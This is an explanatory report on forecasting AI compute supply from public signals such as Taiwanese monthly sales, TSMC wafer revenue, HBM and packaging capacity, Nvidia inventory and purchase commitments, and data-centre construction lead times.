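# Early warning signs of changes in AI compute supply

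## What compute supply means and how early each signal can arrive

AI compute supply is the amount of AI chip capacity that is installed, powered and ready to use. Companies use it to train AI models and run them for customers, and most of the large ones have said publicly that they want more than they can buy. No public register lists the total, but every chip passes through factories, ports and data centres on its way into service, leaving records such as suppliers' monthly sales, customs declarations, building permits and satellite images of data centres under construction. Some of these records appear years before the chips run, and others only afterwards. How much warning a record gives depends on how long the remaining steps take, how late the record comes out, and how long a careful reader has to wait before treating a change as real.

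### Counting chips and power

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has done much of the public measurement in this field. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

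Raw chip counts are a poor measure of supply. A newer chip does several times the work of an older one, and suppliers do not agree on what counts as one chip. In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced two million more GPUs for Amazon's data centres in 2027 and 2028. TechRadar's *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees* (2026) points out that neither company said whether a GPU meant a whole package or one of the silicon dies inside it. Nvidia's Rubin package holds two compute dies and its Rubin Ultra package holds four, so the announcement could mean two million packages or fewer than one million.

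The H100-equivalent (H100e) gets round both problems. It is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips in 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and that most frontier training runs do without. Epoch AI, in the documentation of its data-centre database, therefore halves it:

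H100e = (number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The measured growth in compute supply can depend heavily on the unit used. Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were more powerful, according to the research listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a great deal when a model is answering users. On Epoch AI's separate index for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks), world capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An accurate forecast in H100e can therefore still be a poor estimate of how much work the chips can do for customers.

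A data centre's power figure may refer to its IT power or to the whole facility. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, but the ordinary processors, memory and networking in its server also use power. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 AI chips and can need up to 142 kilowatts, according to Nvidia technical documents cited in IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. That is nearly 2 kilowatts per chip before any cooling. To estimate the whole facility's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for sites of large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A "one-gigawatt data centre" may therefore have only 710 to 830 megawatts of IT power if the gigawatt refers to the whole facility.

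### From wafer to power-on

Most AI chips start at TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes the logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, on 12-inch silicon wafers that each hold dozens of dies. Epoch AI estimates in the documentation of its chip-components dataset that testing and cutting take one to four weeks. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. TSMC then joins the dies and memory into one chip through advanced packaging, or CoWoS. Packaging can't begin until the memory is available, and packaging, final assembly and testing then take about eight weeks.

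A finished chip goes through several more steps before it can be used. Suppliers mount it on a circuit board with other parts to make a module. Server makers, most of them Taiwanese, then build the modules into servers and racks. Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data*, a guide by the Taipei-based writer Tim Culpan, names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron, Quanta and Wiwynn among them. After the racks are delivered to the buyer, technicians install them and connect them to power, cooling and the network. The chips count as usable supply only once the operator energises the racks, meaning that they have power and can run.

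Epoch AI gives rough timings for the middle of this chain. It assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the finished chip is sold (range 8 to 14). It counts from the completed wafer, which leaves out fabrication time, because TSMC reports revenue from wafers it has shipped. The chip enters packaging about 8 weeks before sale (range 6 to 10), and Epoch AI counts the memory at the same point, though with a wider range of 8 to 16 weeks. It assumes another quarter, or 13 weeks, between sale and deployment. On these assumptions, the logic wafer is complete about 23 weeks before anyone can use the chip, and packaging starts about 21 weeks before.

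Because the eight-week lag between packaging and sale is most of a quarter, Epoch AI assumes that two-thirds of the chips sold in one quarter were packaged in the quarter before. A jump in packaging in autumn would appear mainly in winter sales. Installation takes another quarter, so most of the added compute would come into use in spring.

These are typical durations from industry sources, and Epoch AI warns that real ones vary by chip, designer and quarter. Some chips are also made but not delivered. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia likely meant to sell them to Chinese customers once exports were approved. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, so this stock was about 700,000 H100e that had used wafers, memory and packaging without reaching any user. An analyst who counted those chips at the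 packaging stage and added 21 weeks would have forecast compute that did not arrive.

### Flow and stock

"Supply" can refer to a flow or a stock. The flow is the compute that comes into use over a period, usually a quarter or a year. The stock, or fleet, is all the AI chips in users' hands at one moment, which equals the sum of past flows minus retired chips. Epoch AI estimates the stock by adding up quarterly sales, for Nvidia from 2022 onwards. It estimates that a chip lasts 3 to 6 years, and because sales have grown so fast, the oldest chips make up little of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e.

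According to Epoch AI, the quarterly flow has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. This growth rate determines how much a change in the flow affects the stock. If growth is steady and retirements are negligible, the stock grows at the same rate as the flow, so a year ago the stock was 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of today's level. The past year's flow makes up the other 60%. Over one quarter, the stock grows by a factor of 2.5^(1/4), or about 1.26, so the latest quarter's flow is about 20% of the stock.

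Suppose a packaging fault cuts one quarter's output by 10%. The fleet ends up about 2% smaller than it would have been, which few users would notice. If the 10% shortfall lasts a year, the fleet ends up 6% smaller. The same event can look alarming in a supplier's quarterly sales but trivial in the worldwide total, so forecasters should say which one they are forecasting.

### Chips delivered and space to run them

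A chip in a warehouse adds nothing to usable supply. Neither does an empty hall with a live substation next to it. For any one owner,

usable compute = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (chips that the powered space can run)

Before choosing a signal, a forecaster has to know whether chips or power is scarce. A company that has received 100,000 chips but has power and cooling for only 80,000 can use 80,000. Another 20,000 chips would not change that, but another 20 megawatts of IT power, at 2 kilowatts per chip, would bring 10,000 of the idle chips into service. The company's usable compute over the next few months therefore depends almost entirely on its substation, and activity at chip packaging plants would not help predict it. The reverse is true for an owner with spare power and too few chips.

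The slowest component limits how many AI chips can be made, and that component has changed from advanced packaging (TSMC's CoWoS) to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 98% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. TSMC raised capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 over 2025, and the four designers' share ran between 83% and 86% from the second quarter of that year. Their share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 64–68% through 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Leading-edge logic wafers were never close to running out, since AI chips used only about 10% of TSMC's in 2025.

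The quarterly figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI singles out those for packaging in early 2025 and memory in late 2025 as sensitive to its assumptions. But the shift in the constraint from packaging to memory matches industry reports that SK Hynix and Micron had both sold out for the year. An analyst still tracking packaging in the second half of 2025 would have seen spare capacity and expected faster growth than the memory makers could support. Counting finished chips would not have revealed the memory constraint either, because chip counts do not show which component is limiting production, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes.

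A shortage of electricity can also limit compute supply. In October 2026 Business Insider reported, from internal emails, that Amazon Web Services (AWS) expected about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and around $3 billion a month after that. Some AWS data centres lacked the electricity to run them, so Amazon was keeping part of the equipment in warehouses. The industry uses the term "dark GPUs" for GPUs that a company has bought but cannot yet switch on or fully use (Singh 2026, *Explained*). Epoch AI has collected analyst and press estimates of $3 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, so $5 billion buys some 1,250 to 1,700 racks. At 142 kilowatts each, those need roughly 180 to 240 megawatts of IT power.

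Nobody outside Amazon knows how many of the racks stood idle. IBTimes UK notes that the report does not show that all the incoming systems were unused, and an Amazon spokesperson called staging finished hardware near its destination "best business practice". Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the same story, reports that AWS used to take ownership of racks once they had moved to the data centre, but may now do so before the site is ready. If so, more time passes between sale and power-on than before, and assuming one quarter from sale to deployment underestimates the delay for those racks.

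Wider evidence also suggests that powered space is scarce. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) cites figures from the analysts Sightline Climate showing that developers had slated at least 16 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity for 2026 but had only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Because builds typically take 12 to 18 months, most of the other 11 gigawatts had little chance of being finished on time. This evidence doesn't establish whether chips or powered space are scarcer worldwide. Amazon had more racks than some of its sites could power, but as of late 2025 Epoch AI still thought memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production.

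There may be no single answer, because the relation between chips and powered space holds for each owner and, strictly, for each site. If one company has 20,000 chips too many and another has powered space for 20,000 more, the world totals match, but 20,000 chips sit idle until someone moves, sells or rents chips or space. Taking the smaller of the two world totals will therefore tend to overstate usable compute.

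### What makes a signal useful

A signal can be judged on its lead time, accuracy and verifiability. Lead time is how far ahead of the change in usable compute the signal arrives. Accuracy is how often the change follows and how close the signal was on its size and date. In Wisconsin, for example, Microsoft's builders paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in January 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that the phase would probably take longer than planned. Anyone who had used the start of construction to predict when the new capacity would arrive would have had to revise the date. Verifiability is whether an outsider can repeat the check. Anyone can download a Taiwanese company's monthly sales from the official filing system, but hardly anyone can check the emails behind the AWS story.

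Early signals are often weaker evidence of compute. Construction of a new chip factory begins years before it produces any chips, but at that point nobody can say how many AI chips it will make, or for whom. Turning cooling fans at a data centre are good evidence of compute, but by then the compute is already running.

Economists sort indicators into leading, coincident and lagging ones, and the same terms work here with power-on as the reference point. Leading signals, such as packaging volumes, permits and roof construction, change before usable compute does. Coincident signals, such as a site's electrical load, change at about the same time. Lagging signals, such as a cloud company's revenue from customers renting the new machines, change afterwards. The label depends on which event the signal is compared with. A server maker's sales lag the packaging of the chips inside the servers but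 come before those servers start running. If data on a leading signal is published late enough, it arrives after the compute is already running.

### A calendar of physical leads

The physical lead is the time between an observed event and when the resulting compute can be used. Culpan offers a rule of thumb for the whole electronics supply chain, counting back from the final product. Factory construction starts 36 months ahead, and equipment moves in at 24 months. Chip production starts 12 to 18 months ahead, packaged chips and other components come at 6 to 12 months, module assembly at 3 to 6, and final assembly at 0 to 6. He expects many exceptions. New and complicated products take longer because every company in the chain is still learning to make them, and consumer electronics can be much faster.

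The gigawatt-scale data centres that Epoch AI follows take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to gigawatt scale in 12 months, and listed it among five sites of that size due in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years from empty land to operation.

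These figures depend on what counts as finished. Campuses open building by building, so Epoch AI records when a campus first operates and when it passes one gigawatt as separate milestones. It also assumes that first operation comes 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, it postpones the date until there is evidence of both.

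| Observed event | Physical lead | Counted to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory construction starts | 36 months | Final product | Culpium |
| Equipment moves into the factory | 24 months | Final product | Culpium |
| Gigawatt data centre construction starts | Just over 12 to about 43 months | Operation | GlobeSt |
| Chip production starts | 12–18 months | Final product | Culpium |
| Packaged chip and other components | 6–12 months | Final product | Culpium |
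| Module assembly | 3–6 months | Final product | Culpium |
| Final assembly | 0–6 months | Final product | Culpium |
| Logic wafer complete | 23 weeks (21–27) | Deployment | Epoch AI, plus one quarter |
| Memory joins the package | 21 weeks (21–29) | Deployment | Epoch AI, plus one quarter |
| Chip enters packaging | 21 weeks (19–23) | Deployment | Epoch AI, plus one quarter |
| Data-centre roof complete | 21 weeks (150 days) | First operation | Epoch AI |
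| Chip sold | 13 weeks | Deployment | Epoch AI |

Culpan's and Epoch AI's chip figures disagree. Culpan places the packaged chip 6 to 12 months before the final product, while Epoch AI's lags put packaging less than 5 months before deployment, even though deployment comes after the final product. The most likely reason is that Culpan is describing electronics in general and working back from a product launch, while Epoch AI is describing AI chips already in volume production, which buyers take as fast as Nvidia can ship them. Neither has published measured times for individual batches. Epoch AI's shorter lead times are the better guide to changes in the output of an existing chip, while Culpan's are better for a new chip generation or a new factory.

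A chip factory takes longer to build than most data centres, so a shortage that requires new factories will last longer, and be visible further in advance, than one that requires only new data centres. However, connecting a data centre to the grid can also take years.

### From physical lead to usable warning

People outside the companies learn of these events only when a record of them is released. This delay, the publication lag, varies a lot between sources. South Korea publishes each month's trade figures on the 1st of the following month, and Taiwan requires every listed company to publish its monthly sales by the 10th. Quarterly accounts take longer. Amazon, for example, presented its results for the second quarter of 2026 on 30 July, 30 days after the quarter ended. Low-resolution satellite images arrive roughly every three days when the weather allows, but high-resolution ones are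 sporadic, so a useful picture may take days or weeks.

The release date understates the delay for anything published monthly or quarterly, because the events covered are spread over the whole period. By the end of a month, the average event in that month is already about two weeks old. The average shipment in the Korean figures is therefore a little over two weeks old on release, and the average sale in the Taiwanese figures is about three and a half weeks old. In quarterly accounts published a month after the quarter ends, the average event is about eleven weeks old.

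Monthly figures are also noisy, so Culpan advises caution with month-on-month changes and prefers comparisons with the same month a year earlier. He groups January with February because the date of the Lunar New Year holiday changes each year. Waiting two more months to confirm a change is a reasonable but arbitrary rule, and it may not be enough. Even with quarterly data going back to 2023, Epoch AI could not tell in October 2026 whether growth in new computing capacity had slowed further. The slowdown in its figures was not statistically significant and may have been only a lull between chip generations.

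What remains after both delays is the usable warning:

usable warning = physical lead − publication lag − time to confirm the change

Suppose a drop in packaging output shows up in a Taiwanese packaging company's monthly sales. Packaging happens about 8 weeks before a chip is sold and 21 weeks before it is deployed. Publishing the sales figures takes about 3.5 weeks, and waiting for two confirming months takes about 9 more. That leaves about 9 weeks of warning before the missing chips would have gone into service. Using Epoch AI's range for the packaging stage, the warning is about 7 to 11 weeks. Acting after one confirming month would add another 4.

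Nine weeks is a favourable estimate because it assumes that the sales figures follow packaging closely. TSMC, which does most of the packaging, does not disclose its packaging capacity, and its monthly sales cover every kind of chip it makes. Korean memory exports give slightly more warning, about 10 weeks, because the figures come out sooner. Any time the memory spends in stock before packaging adds to that. At the top of Epoch AI's range for memory, 16 weeks before sale, the usable warning reaches 18 weeks.

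Quarterly accounts give only about two weeks' warning, because a chip sale comes 13 weeks before deployment and the average sale is about 11 weeks old when the accounts appear. A reader who waits for a second quarter to confirm the change learns of it about 11 weeks after deployment. Sales figures in the accounts are therefore more useful for checking earlier signals than as a warning, though managers' statements about coming quarters can give earlier notice. Epoch AI's estimates of component use depend on even later information. To estimate how much memory and packaging the chip designers used in the last quarter of 2025, it needed figures or projections for chips sold in the first quarter of 2026. Its dataset is useful for establishing how long the stages take, but it arrives too late to warn of a change in them.

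A finished data center roof has a physical lead time of about 21 weeks, the same as packaging, but it gives much longer usable warning because it is a single visible event rather than a change in a noisy monthly series. Allowing three weeks to get a clear image and a second one to confirm it leaves about 18 weeks. Missing cooling or power equipment can still delay the opening, and the roof gives no information about chips. The warning is therefore most useful for tracking an owner who already has racks in a warehouse.

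## Reading suppliers' revenue, inventories and capacity

Suppliers' accounts are the main public evidence of how many AI chips are on the way. The figures are in money, so a forecaster has to convert them into wafers, memory and packages, work out which of these limits chip output, and then correct for chips that companies have made but not delivered. Taiwanese companies' monthly sales figures come out first but contain the least detail. The quarterly accounts of TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia provide more.

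### Taiwan's monthly sales reports

Each Taiwanese filing gives a company's sales for the month, the previous month and the same month a year earlier, plus a running total for the year. The March filing therefore contains first-quarter sales, well before the quarterly accounts come out. For later quarters, the reader subtracts the running total at the end of the previous quarter from the total at the end of the current one.

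Culpium sorts the companies by their place in the supply chain. TSMC and the packaging company ASE are upstream. Gigabyte and Delta, which supply server parts, are in the middle, and server makers such as Quanta and Inventec are downstream. United Integrated Services and Favite help build and equip factories, so their sales move first. Most Taiwanese companies work at one stage, unlike Samsung in South Korea, which combines several. Hon Hai is an exception and works at every stage. Official industry totals are less helpful than a hand-picked group of companies because Acer, a PC brand with no factories, is in the same category as the manufacturer Wistron.

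TSMC's monthly revenue is a weak guide to demand for AI chips because they make up a small share of its output. A 20% fall in AI chip orders in 2025 would have lowered leading-edge production by only about 2%. Server makers' sales track AI demand more closely, but they come later in the supply chain.

Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most seasonal swings, but Lunar New Year still distorts the comparison because its date moves. It fell on 29 January in 2025 and 17 February in 2026. Suppose a factory ships the same amount every working day, and works 16 days in January and 20 in February of the first year, then 21 and 15 in the second. January sales rise 31% and February sales fall 25%, but the total for the two months, which Culpan recommends using, does not change.

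Year-on-year growth reacts slowly to a turning point. If a company's monthly sales grow at a steady rate that doubles them every year, and then stop growing, year-on-year growth is still 89% after one month and 68% after three. A forecaster should therefore watch how quickly the growth rate is falling, as well as its level. Rolling 12-month totals, which Culpan also finds useful, are smoother but react even more slowly.

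Currency moves can also make sales appear to change when they haven't. Many exporters earn US dollars and report in New Taiwan dollars. If a server maker sells $1 billion of racks in each of two months while the exchange rate goes from 32 to 29 New Taiwan dollars per US dollar, its reported sales fall by 9%. Culpan suggests converting exporters' sales to US dollars. The month's average rate is good enough for this.

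The monthly filings have no inventory figures. A rack counts as a sale whether the buyer installs it or puts it in a warehouse. Culpan uses electronics distributors' sales and trade data as an imperfect proxy for inventory buildup.

### From TSMC's revenue to wafers

Every quarter TSMC publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each manufacturing process. The 3 nm and 5 nm processes are the relevant ones, since the leading chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use one or the other. (Chips marketed as 4 nm belong to the 5 nm family.) The conversion is

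wafers = revenue ÷ average price per wafer

TSMC's 5 nm revenue was $10.08 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At Epoch AI's central price of $17,500 a wafer, that is 576,000 wafers. Its price range of $16,000 to $19,000 implies between 531,000 and 630,000. To estimate the world total, Epoch AI divides the central figure by TSMC's share of leading-edge capacity, which it assumes is 90%, and gets 640,000.

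SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has published its own estimates of the number of 3 nm wafers. The last column below divides TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis's count to give the implied average price per wafer.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI, at $20,000 a wafer | SemiAnalysis | Price that reconciles them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87B | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
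| Second | $6.03B | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64B | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01B | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

SemiAnalysis's figures for output are 4–12% lower than Epoch AI's, which is fairly close, but the two differ more on growth. Between the first and fourth quarters, output rose 64% on Epoch AI's figures and 79% on SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may explain the difference, because the real average price shifts with the mix of customers and process variants. Price may not fully explain it, because in two of the four quarters the price needed to reconcile the figures is above Epoch AI's own upper bound of $22,000. Assuming a fixed price also makes any price rise look like an increase in wafer output. Customs records can help with this because they sometimes give quantities.

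Getting from wafers to chips takes two more estimates:

chips = wafers × chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Die yield is the fraction of dies that pass testing, usually 50–85% at advanced nodes. Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that survive assembly, about 95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS. Suppose a wafer holds enough dies for 30 two-die chips. With 70% die yield and 97% packaging yield, 10,000 wafers make about 204,000 chips. If die yield is anywhere from 50% to 85%, the same wafers make between 146,000 and 247,000. Nobody outside TSMC and its customers knows the true yield, so the error from estimating it can be larger than the error in the wafer count.

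TSMC's revenue by process does not separate AI chips from phone and PC chips. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. TSMC's wafer count therefore gives only an upper limit on AI chip output, and actual output in 2025 was far below it.

### Memory and packaging capacity

The memory makers don't consistently publish separate HBM revenue. They do drop hints. SK Hynix said that HBM made up roughly 30% of its revenue from DRAM (the broader class of memory that includes HBM) in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and nearly reached $2 billion two quarters later. Epoch AI scales these up using market shares from the research firm Counterpoint:

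world HBM market = one company's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

The estimated market size is sensitive to the assumed market share. If a company earns $2 billion from HBM, a 20% share implies a $10 billion market and a 22% share implies $9.1 billion. Epoch AI checks its quarterly figures against Micron's annual market totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, and trusts the annual totals more.

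Its quarterly series includes a drop that an analyst could have mistaken for the start of a slowdown in AI chips. The HBM market fell 13%, from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the next, after Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM ahead of US export controls that took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. Between the two quarters, HBM purchases by buyers other than the four big designers fell from roughly $2.65 billion to about $940 million, while the four designers' purchases rose.

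The number of chips that a given amount of HBM can supply also depends on how much memory each chip uses. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB and its B300 has 288 GB, so a million gigabytes is enough for 12,500 H100s or about 3,500 B300s. HBM output can therefore rise while the number of chips falls, though each newer chip does more work.

Outsiders rely on analysts' year-end estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, which are 35,000–40,000 wafers a month for 2024, 65,000–75,000 for 2025 and 90,000–110,000 for 2026. Because capacity grows during the year, annual output depends on the year's average capacity. If capacity grows steadily between the midpoints of these ranges, TSMC could package about 645,000 wafers in 2025 and 1.02 million in 2026. Output would then rise by 58% in 2026, while year-end capacity would rise by 43%.

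The number of chips will grow more slowly than that if packages get bigger, because fewer fit on a wafer. New designs can also have poor yields at first. TSMC's new version of CoWoS for Nvidia's Blackwell chips started with lower yields, and a change to a mask (the pattern used to print a circuit layer) fixed the problem by late 2024.

TSMC's own lines are also becoming a less complete measure of advanced packaging capacity. In November 2026, Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reported Nvidia agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and further investment in the billions at SPIL, both meant to expand advanced packaging. SPIL belongs to ASE, so growth there should eventually appear in ASE's monthly sales.

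Analysts' estimates of packaging use agree well for some companies and poorly for others. For Nvidia in 2024, JP Morgan estimated 192,000 wafers and Epoch AI 187,000. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimated 51,000, while JP Morgan estimated 70,000 for Broadcom, a figure that may include chips for other customers. None of these analysts can count the wafers, and some may draw on the same industry sources, so close agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

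### Finding the scarcest component

With all three components converted into chips, possible output is

the smallest of (logic wafers × good chips per wafer), (packaging wafers × good packages per wafer) and (memory ÷ memory per chip)

where each quantity is the amount available for AI chips. Outsiders rarely know that amount. Epoch AI works backwards from estimated chip production, calculates how much of each component those chips must have used, and divides by world supply. The component with a share closest to 100% is the most likely constraint.

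Epoch AI has done this for 2025 with two sets of assumptions. In one analysis, it estimated that the four designers used over 90% of both packaging and HBM and about 12% of leading-edge logic. Its quarterly dataset puts the shares at about 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The analysis assumes that logic is made 16 weeks before shipment and that half of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging, while the dataset assumes 10 weeks and 70%. The designers had plenty of room to use more logic under either set, but the packaging and HBM shares are close enough for these assumptions to affect how they compare.

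According to Epoch AI's guide to the dataset, the unused remainder includes purchases by other chip designers, stocks held by partners, and errors in the model, so it is not necessarily spare capacity. In about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. Annual figures are more reliable for identifying a constraint, but a forecaster needs to know about the current quarter, so it helps to check the calculation against prices and company statements.

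In late 2026 those still point to memory. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke in August of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected demand to exceed supply at least until early 2028, Manufacturing Dive reported. High prices alone would not prove that memory is the constraint, because phone and PC makers compete for it too. The three components also leave out the substrate, the base on which a chip package sits. Epoch AI counts it among auxiliary parts, so its calculation would not show a substrate shortage. Hardwareluxx reports that the Taiwanese company Kinsus will raise its substrate capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold, which suggests that Nvidia sees a risk there.

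### Chips in stock

Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in late January 2026, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the total to data-centre GPUs. It assumes that the raw materials for those GPUs are largely HBM, and that about 70% of the work in process has already entered packaging. Dividing each amount by the cost of making a chip gives a rough count of chips, most of which would normally ship within a quarter.

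The 700,000 unsold H200s contradict that last assumption. At a production cost of $3,480 each, they are worth about $2.45 billion, more than a quarter of the value of all finished goods. They make up an even larger share of the number of finished chips, because an H200 costs less to make than a Blackwell.

Nvidia later shipped $2.4 billion of data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). This is close to the $2.45 billion of stranded stock only by coincidence, because inventory is valued at production cost and revenue at the selling price. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would be fewer than 100,000 chips. The rest of the stranded stock may have gone elsewhere or may still be in stock. The US Commerce Department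 released new export controls in November, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, so any remaining chips could be hard to sell.

Write-downs also need care because they can cover more than finished chips. In early 2025, US licence rules blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase obligations, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of its filing. Only $1.9 billion of that was inventory, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000–700,000 chips. Treating the whole charge as finished chips would have given an estimate of around 1.4 to 1.7 million.

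Inventory can also rise because a new product is coming. Nvidia's inventory grew from $11 billion to $15 billion in one quarter of 2025 as it increased production of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, according to S&P Global (2025). By July 2026 it had reached $31.6 billion, and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributed the latest rise to preparations for Vera Rubin, the next generation. Inventory had doubled in a year, but so had sales, which makes the increase less alarming. Dividing inventory by the quarter's average daily cost of sales gives the number of days of sales it would cover.

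| Quarter ended | Inventory | Cost of sales | Days covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $15.0B | $12.9B | 106 |
| April 2026 | $25.8B | $20.5B | 115 |
| July 2026 | $31.6B | $24.1B | 119 |

Inventory had grown only slightly faster than the business. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion the following quarter, so the inventory build was a sign of more chips to come.

When finished goods grow much faster than work in process, chips may be piling up unsold. AMD's finished goods doubled in 2025, from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, while its work in process grew by only 11%. Sales of its MI325X had been weaker than expected, export controls had interrupted sales of another chip, and its data-centre AI revenue then fell in early 2026. The AMD evidence is weak, however, because Epoch AI's estimate of the AI share of its inventory ranges from 15% to 70%.

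This method does not work for Google and Amazon, because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. For Amazon, Epoch AI instead estimated 390,000 Trainium chips for the first quarter of 2026 by extending the 2025 trend. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a dataset, but it cannot give early warning of a change in supply, because it assumes that the trend continues.

### Purchase commitments and company forecasts

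Nvidia's supply commitments are what it has agreed to buy from suppliers, including parts and manufacturing capacity. According to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware), they rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly because of memory contracts. The split by year is more useful than the total. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2028 covers most of calendar 2027.

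| Fiscal year | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 2027 | $92B | $69B |
| 2028 | $87B | $203B |
| 2029 | $88B | $92B |
| 2030 and later | $12B | $26B |
| Total | $279B | $390B |

Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027, rose by $116 billion in one quarter, more than its total commitments rose. Nvidia was therefore securing supply mainly for 2027. This is fairly strong evidence that it expects to make many more chips that year, because it would lose money on supply it ordered but could not use, as it did with the H20.

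The size of the increase is harder to interpret. Memory prices have been rising, and Kress said they had risen more than Nvidia expected. If memory costs 50% more, the same money buys a third less of it. Commitments also don't turn into chips on a fixed schedule. Nvidia's forecasts for the quarter to January 2027 imply a cost of sales of about $37 billion, yet $69 billion of commitments fall in that quarter. Much of the difference is probably inventory, prepayments or parts for later chips.

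Management forecasts can signal changes in supply earlier than the accounts, especially when supply limits sales. In August 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that demand would support growth of much more than 70% in the next fiscal year but that "our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%", according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% in November, citing stronger demand and manufacturing capacity that it expected to secure. It also plans new prices for that fiscal year to cover higher costs, so chip output may grow less than revenue.

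Short-range forecasts can also mislead. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, 20% more than in the quarter before, and forecast about $130 billion for the next. Total revenue would grow by 12%, but revenue per week would grow by only 4%, because the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. This may not be an early sign of a slowdown, since Nvidia had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and beat it by 7%. If it does so again, revenue per week will grow by about 12%.

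Broadcom's forecasts can substitute for Google's missing inventory figures. The company expected $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking and attributed 85% of the rest, or $5.46 billion, to Google's TPUs. It based its estimate of 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter partly on that figure. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 261,000 to 628,000, so only a very large change would be detectable.

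### Double ordering and late capacity

Customers' orders are weaker evidence than a chip designer's commitments to its own suppliers. In a shortage, buyers have a reason to order more than they need, or to place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later, which is known as double ordering. Suppose a cloud company needs 100,000 chips but expects suppliers to deliver only two-thirds of its order, so it orders 150,000. When supply improves enough to fill the order, the company cancels 50,000 chips, and the order book shrinks by a third even though the company's needs haven't changed.

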